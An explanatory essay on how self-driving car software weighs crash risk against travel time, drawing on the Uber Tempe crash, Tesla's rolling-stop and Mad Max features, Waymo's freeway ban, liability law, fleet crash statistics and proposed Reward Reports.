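The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the label changed. As a result, it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. The delay took up one second of that time, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

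The car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. By a simple calculation, braking at 7 m/s² over that distance, with neither the delay nor the limit on abrupt braking, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. If Uber had removed only the delay, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, and if it had removed only the limit, about 37 mph.

A designer can weigh false alarms against missed ones the same way as delay against crashes. If braking hard for nothing causes a $50,000 rear-end collision one time in 100, it costs $500 on average. With a death valued at $13.7 million, hard braking is then worthwhile if even 1 alarm in about 27,000 is real and braking would prevent the death. Uber's engineers counted on the operator to intervene, so the delay doesn't prove that they valued a pedestrian's life at less than $13.7 million. The operator was streaming a television show on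 her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its decision to put one person in each car instead of two.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when the object's label changed, and to brake up to its limit even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it. In October 2020 Tesla gave some cars a feature that let them roll through junctions with stop signs on every side. Tesla listed the conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The driver had to enable the feature in a settings profile. The car had to be moving below 5.6 mph with good visibility, every road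 at the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

People wrote these conditions by hand too. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature. The company knew of no collisions or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

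A rolling stop at 5.6 mph saves about 1.25 seconds if the car would otherwise brake and accelerate at 2 m/s². By the official values, that time is worth about 0.8 cents to one person. If every collision caused a minor injury, the saving would justify at most one extra collision in about 5.4 million stops. The absence of known collisions doesn't show whether the feature stayed within that limit, because even 10 million rolling stops without a collision would be consistent with a risk of up to 3 in 10 million, which is above it.

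NHTSA didn't need this calculation, because the law requires a full stop no matter how small the danger is. In practice, the stop sign was a constraint rather than a penalty to weigh against other rewards. A year later, Tesla had to recall 362,758 cars with FSD. Fortune (2023) reported that incomplete stops were again among the reasons, along with cars that didn't always follow speed limits.

### Faster driving as a setting

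Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively FSD drives. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as saying that its "Mad Max" profile has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" profile. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), a trade blog post, says that Tesla promoted Mad Max for drivers who were running late. Tesla's description leaves open whether engineers set the differences between the profiles by hand or the software learned them.

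A rough calculation suggests that the added risk from such a setting might cost more than the time saved is worth. A faster profile that drives 10 miles at 75 mph instead of 65 saves 74 seconds, worth 45 cents to one person. In *The Optimal Agent*, a law article, Haney (2020) cites 40,000 deaths a year on American roads and 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one death per 80 million miles. If the risk of death rises with the fourth power of speed, as in Nilsson's model, the faster drive adds a risk of about 1 in 10 million. The cost of that added risk is $1.32, about three times the value of the time saved.

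The result would reverse on a road with less than a third of the average death rate. But the driver who picks the profile gets the 45 cents, and people in other cars bear part of the risk.

Tesla brought the Mad Max profile back on October 16, 2025, nine days after NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved running a red light or entering an opposing lane. The investigation covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA then contacted Tesla about Mad Max too, and told Reuters that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. It is therefore examining whether a supervising driver has enough time to react to the software's sudden moves.

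That division of responsibility is harder to apply to a robotaxi. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the allegation justifies an investigation.

### Robotaxis that drive on and robotaxis that stop

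On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes an officer steering into the Waymo's path to stop it. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

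Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo returned to freeways in July. After the ban, it issued another recall covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

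Waymo's cars have also stopped when they should have moved. During a 2025 power failure in San Francisco, some halted at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions. In Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a woman describes waiting 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a light. At the official value of time, that delay costs the people in an average car about $28, and the total rises with each additional car in the queue.

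Waymo trains its software partly with reinforcement learning, but the DMV's reasons for the ban cover only what the cars did, not whether a learned value, a hand-written rule or a failure of recognition was to blame. The June recall suggests that recognition failed. If so, a larger penalty would keep cars out of some closed roads but cause more unnecessary detours, and only better recognition would reduce both errors. Suppose a car detects some cones and its software estimates a 1 percent chance that the road is closed. If the penalty is 1,000 points for entering a closure and 60 points for a detour, the car drives on. If the penalty for entering a closure is 10,000 points, it takes the detour, but 99 of every 100 such detours are unnecessary.

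Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the officers in the patrol cars had set up a temporary rule that appears on no sign, and that a human driver would have hung back and followed. A designer can't set a penalty in advance for breaking every such rule.

Tesla has had trouble with needless braking, and some drivers complained that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 and closed it in 2026, after Tesla updated its software and reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints had risen after Tesla announced a recall over the problem in 2021, so the numbers partly reflect publicity.

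### What companies disclose

Uber's braking limits became public because someone died, and Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop became public because of a recall. Waymo mentions rewards and penalties but gives no amounts. Tesla describes its Mad Max profile by comparing it with another profile and doesn't state how much extra risk either accepts.

Regulators can demand more. In December 2025, after receiving 80 reports of possible violations, NHTSA sent Tesla eleven detailed requests (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). It asked for vehicle logs, the software's planned actions in each crash, test results with the criteria behind them, and the reasons for every relevant software change. None of the requests mentions reward values or driving profiles, although some answers might reveal them. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, but must then supply a redacted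 version for the public.

The answers were due on January 19, 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla asked for more time in January and again in February. In March, NHTSA extended the deadline for the request about software changes to April 13 because of the volume of documents. A company that doesn't answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million, which is roughly ten times the official value of one life.

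Companies have a commercial reason to keep reward values secret, since competitors could copy them. They may also fear how a written value for a death would look in court. In the 1970s, Ford gave regulators an analysis of fuel-leak fires that valued a death at about $200,000, a figure based on the government's own. The document damaged Ford's reputation for decades.

### Legal standards without numbers

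Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles for self-driving cars. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. A car only as safe as the average driver would not meet the first aim, because the average includes drunk and sleeping drivers. But the Act doesn't define the standard as a number of injuries per million miles. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

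The standard also sets only a minimum level of safety, and each company decides how to trade off safety beyond that against travel time. Suppose careful drivers would cause 100 injuries over some distance. A company whose cars cause 90 and save each passenger a minute would meet the standard, and so would a company whose cars cause 20 and save no time.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, comes closer to setting the numbers. It forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and then says which ones count as preventable when another vehicle cuts in. If the other vehicle is slower by v metres per second and has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

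v ÷ 12 + 0.35 seconds

For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. The original version also set a minimum following time, which was 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Regulators chose the balance between safety and road space, so the designer can't shorten the gap to save time.

American federal law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, but it doesn't define "unreasonable" numerically. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB noted that there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems. It recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety assessment, which was then voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate each assessment. It also urged states to review applications before granting test permits, which Arizona had not done.

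California requires permits for self-driving cars, and its DMV can restrict them. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to freeways, but this requirement doesn't set a maximum error rate. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 California law also allows police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

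The DMV acted even though Waymo said the freeway construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and claims a much lower crash rate than human drivers. The DMV did not let a good average record offset a specific danger to road workers. The workers have a strong case for this approach, since they gain nothing when passengers elsewhere are safer. The ban may also create other risks, because trips that would have used a freeway now use streets with pedestrians and junctions.

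### What an accident costs the company

Liability law also puts a price on accidents. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that closely resembles the left-turn calculation. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

If courts applied this perfectly and companies always paid the full loss, a company that minimised its own costs would take the precautions that society's values justify. In practice, the payments can be far too low or far too high. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays for half of the deaths its cars cause, at an average of $4 million each, so that a death costs it $2 million on average. If it values a passenger's minute at the official 36 cents, it would accept a death risk of 1 in 5.5 million to save that minute, seven times the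 1 in 38 million that the official values justify. If angry juries raise the average payment to $60 million, a death costs the company $30 million, and it would accept a risk of only about 1 in 83 million.

In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a woman, even though the jury found the driver mainly responsible. That is about 18 times the official value of a life. Most of the award was punishment rather than compensation, and courts can reduce such awards on appeal, so a company can't use the figure directly in its reward function.

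Liability rules also affect how much a crash costs the manufacturer. A driver who must supervise the software may bear much of the liability, which reduces what the manufacturer pays. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim when a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims get paid faster, but the manufacturer pays the full cost only if insurers pursue it or raise its premiums.

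A company can also lose its permit. Waymo lost its freeway service in California over incidents with no reported injuries, including one whose video got more than 3.3 million views. An ordinary rear-end collision that hurts someone might harm the company much less. If a company based its reward values on its own losses, it would give too much weight to incidents that look alarming and too little to injuries that attract no attention.

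### Crash records of automated fleets

Fleet records can show whether a company's cars are less safe than human drivers, starting with the number of crashes per mile. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes on California's public dashboard in 2026, up to November 19. But Waymo runs far more driverless cars there than anyone else. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) says that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles. If a fleet has three times as many crashes but drives four times as far, its crash rate falls by a quarter.

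*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The certainty of a figure like 95 percent depends on the number of crashes it is based on. The invented records below all show a 95 percent reduction. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

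| Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Serious crashes by the fleet | Range for the true reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 72% to 99.9% |
| 40 | 2 | 82% to 99.4% |
| 200 | 10 | 91% to 98% |

Even the widest range in the table would be a large improvement over human drivers. For a fair result, a fleet that drives mainly on city streets in good weather should be compared with people who drive in the same conditions. A company's record of mostly local driving is also weak evidence of safety on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California only in November 2025.

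Deaths are much harder to compare. At one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.5 deaths in 200 million miles, a distance Waymo had passed by 2026. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have an 8 percent chance of driving that far without a death. Ruling out the human rate with 95 percent confidence would take 240 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would need close to a billion miles to do the same.

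Missing data can distort these comparisons further. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office warns that Tesla's figures may leave out some of the worst crashes, because a car can't report a crash automatically if the crash destroys its communication equipment.

A car's crash rate depends on both its driving skill and the risk it was set to accept. A car with fast reactions could crash less often than people do even if its collision penalty is small. An analyst could isolate the effect of the reward values by comparing two versions of the software that differ only in how assertively they drive.

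Suppose a cautious version and a more assertive version of the driving software each make 10 million trips, and the assertive one saves 20 seconds per trip. The total saving is about 55,600 hours, worth $1.2 million. At $1.44 million per serious injury, this would not justify one additional injury. If the cautious version causes 10 serious injuries and the assertive one 14, the extra four outweigh the time saved only if they reflect a real difference in safety. Two equally safe versions would produce a split at least that unfavourable to the assertive one about 27 percent of the time. Detecting an increase of one injury in 10 million trips would take more than a billion trips with each version. Near misses accumulate faster, but to use them the analyst has to know how often a near miss becomes an injury.

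### Reward Reports

Crash records are slow to reveal small errors in the payoffs, so regulators could ask to see the payoffs first. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. It records what a system optimises, which performance measures its designers considered, and why they chose its states, actions and rewards. The designers also state what would make them revise the report, and they update it as they learn how the system behaves in use.

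Their reason is that many of the risks of reinforcement learning arise when designers specify the task, before there is any behaviour to inspect. A city must decide what good traffic flow is before it can judge whether cars have learned to drive well. The team wants outside auditors to check these choices and courts to hear challenges to them. They name trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups as the main readers. They would also like public authorities to certify algorithm designers much as they certify civil engineers.

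For the junction agent with the corrected collision penalty, part of such a report might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Outcomes counted | Delay, collisions, reaching the other side |
| Outcomes left out | Comfort, fuel, delay to cars behind |
| Values | −0.05 points a second, −45 million for a collision, +1 for crossing |
| Reason for the collision value | At most one collision per 500,000 km at the indifference point |
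| Settings that change the trade-off | Step length, time limit, discount factor, when a drive ends |
| Reasons to revise | More collisions than the target, or a kind of hazard missing from training |

A regulator could use these entries to calculate the accepted crash risk for an 8-second wait, about 1 in 112 million, before the car drove anywhere. The last row would also have required Waymo to record what it changed and why after its cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in May 2026.

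In a follow-up paper, members of the team and others wrote sample reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a hypothetical traffic-control system. These are easier to write than a report on a commercial car, because the carmaker has secrets to protect and might be sued over any number in the report.

The reward values could also be misleading on their own, because a car's driving may depend on imitation training and a safety checker as well as on its reward. A useful report would have to cover those parts too. In Uber's car, for example, the most consequential values were a one-second delay and two limits on braking, which a report confined to learned rewards would have left out.
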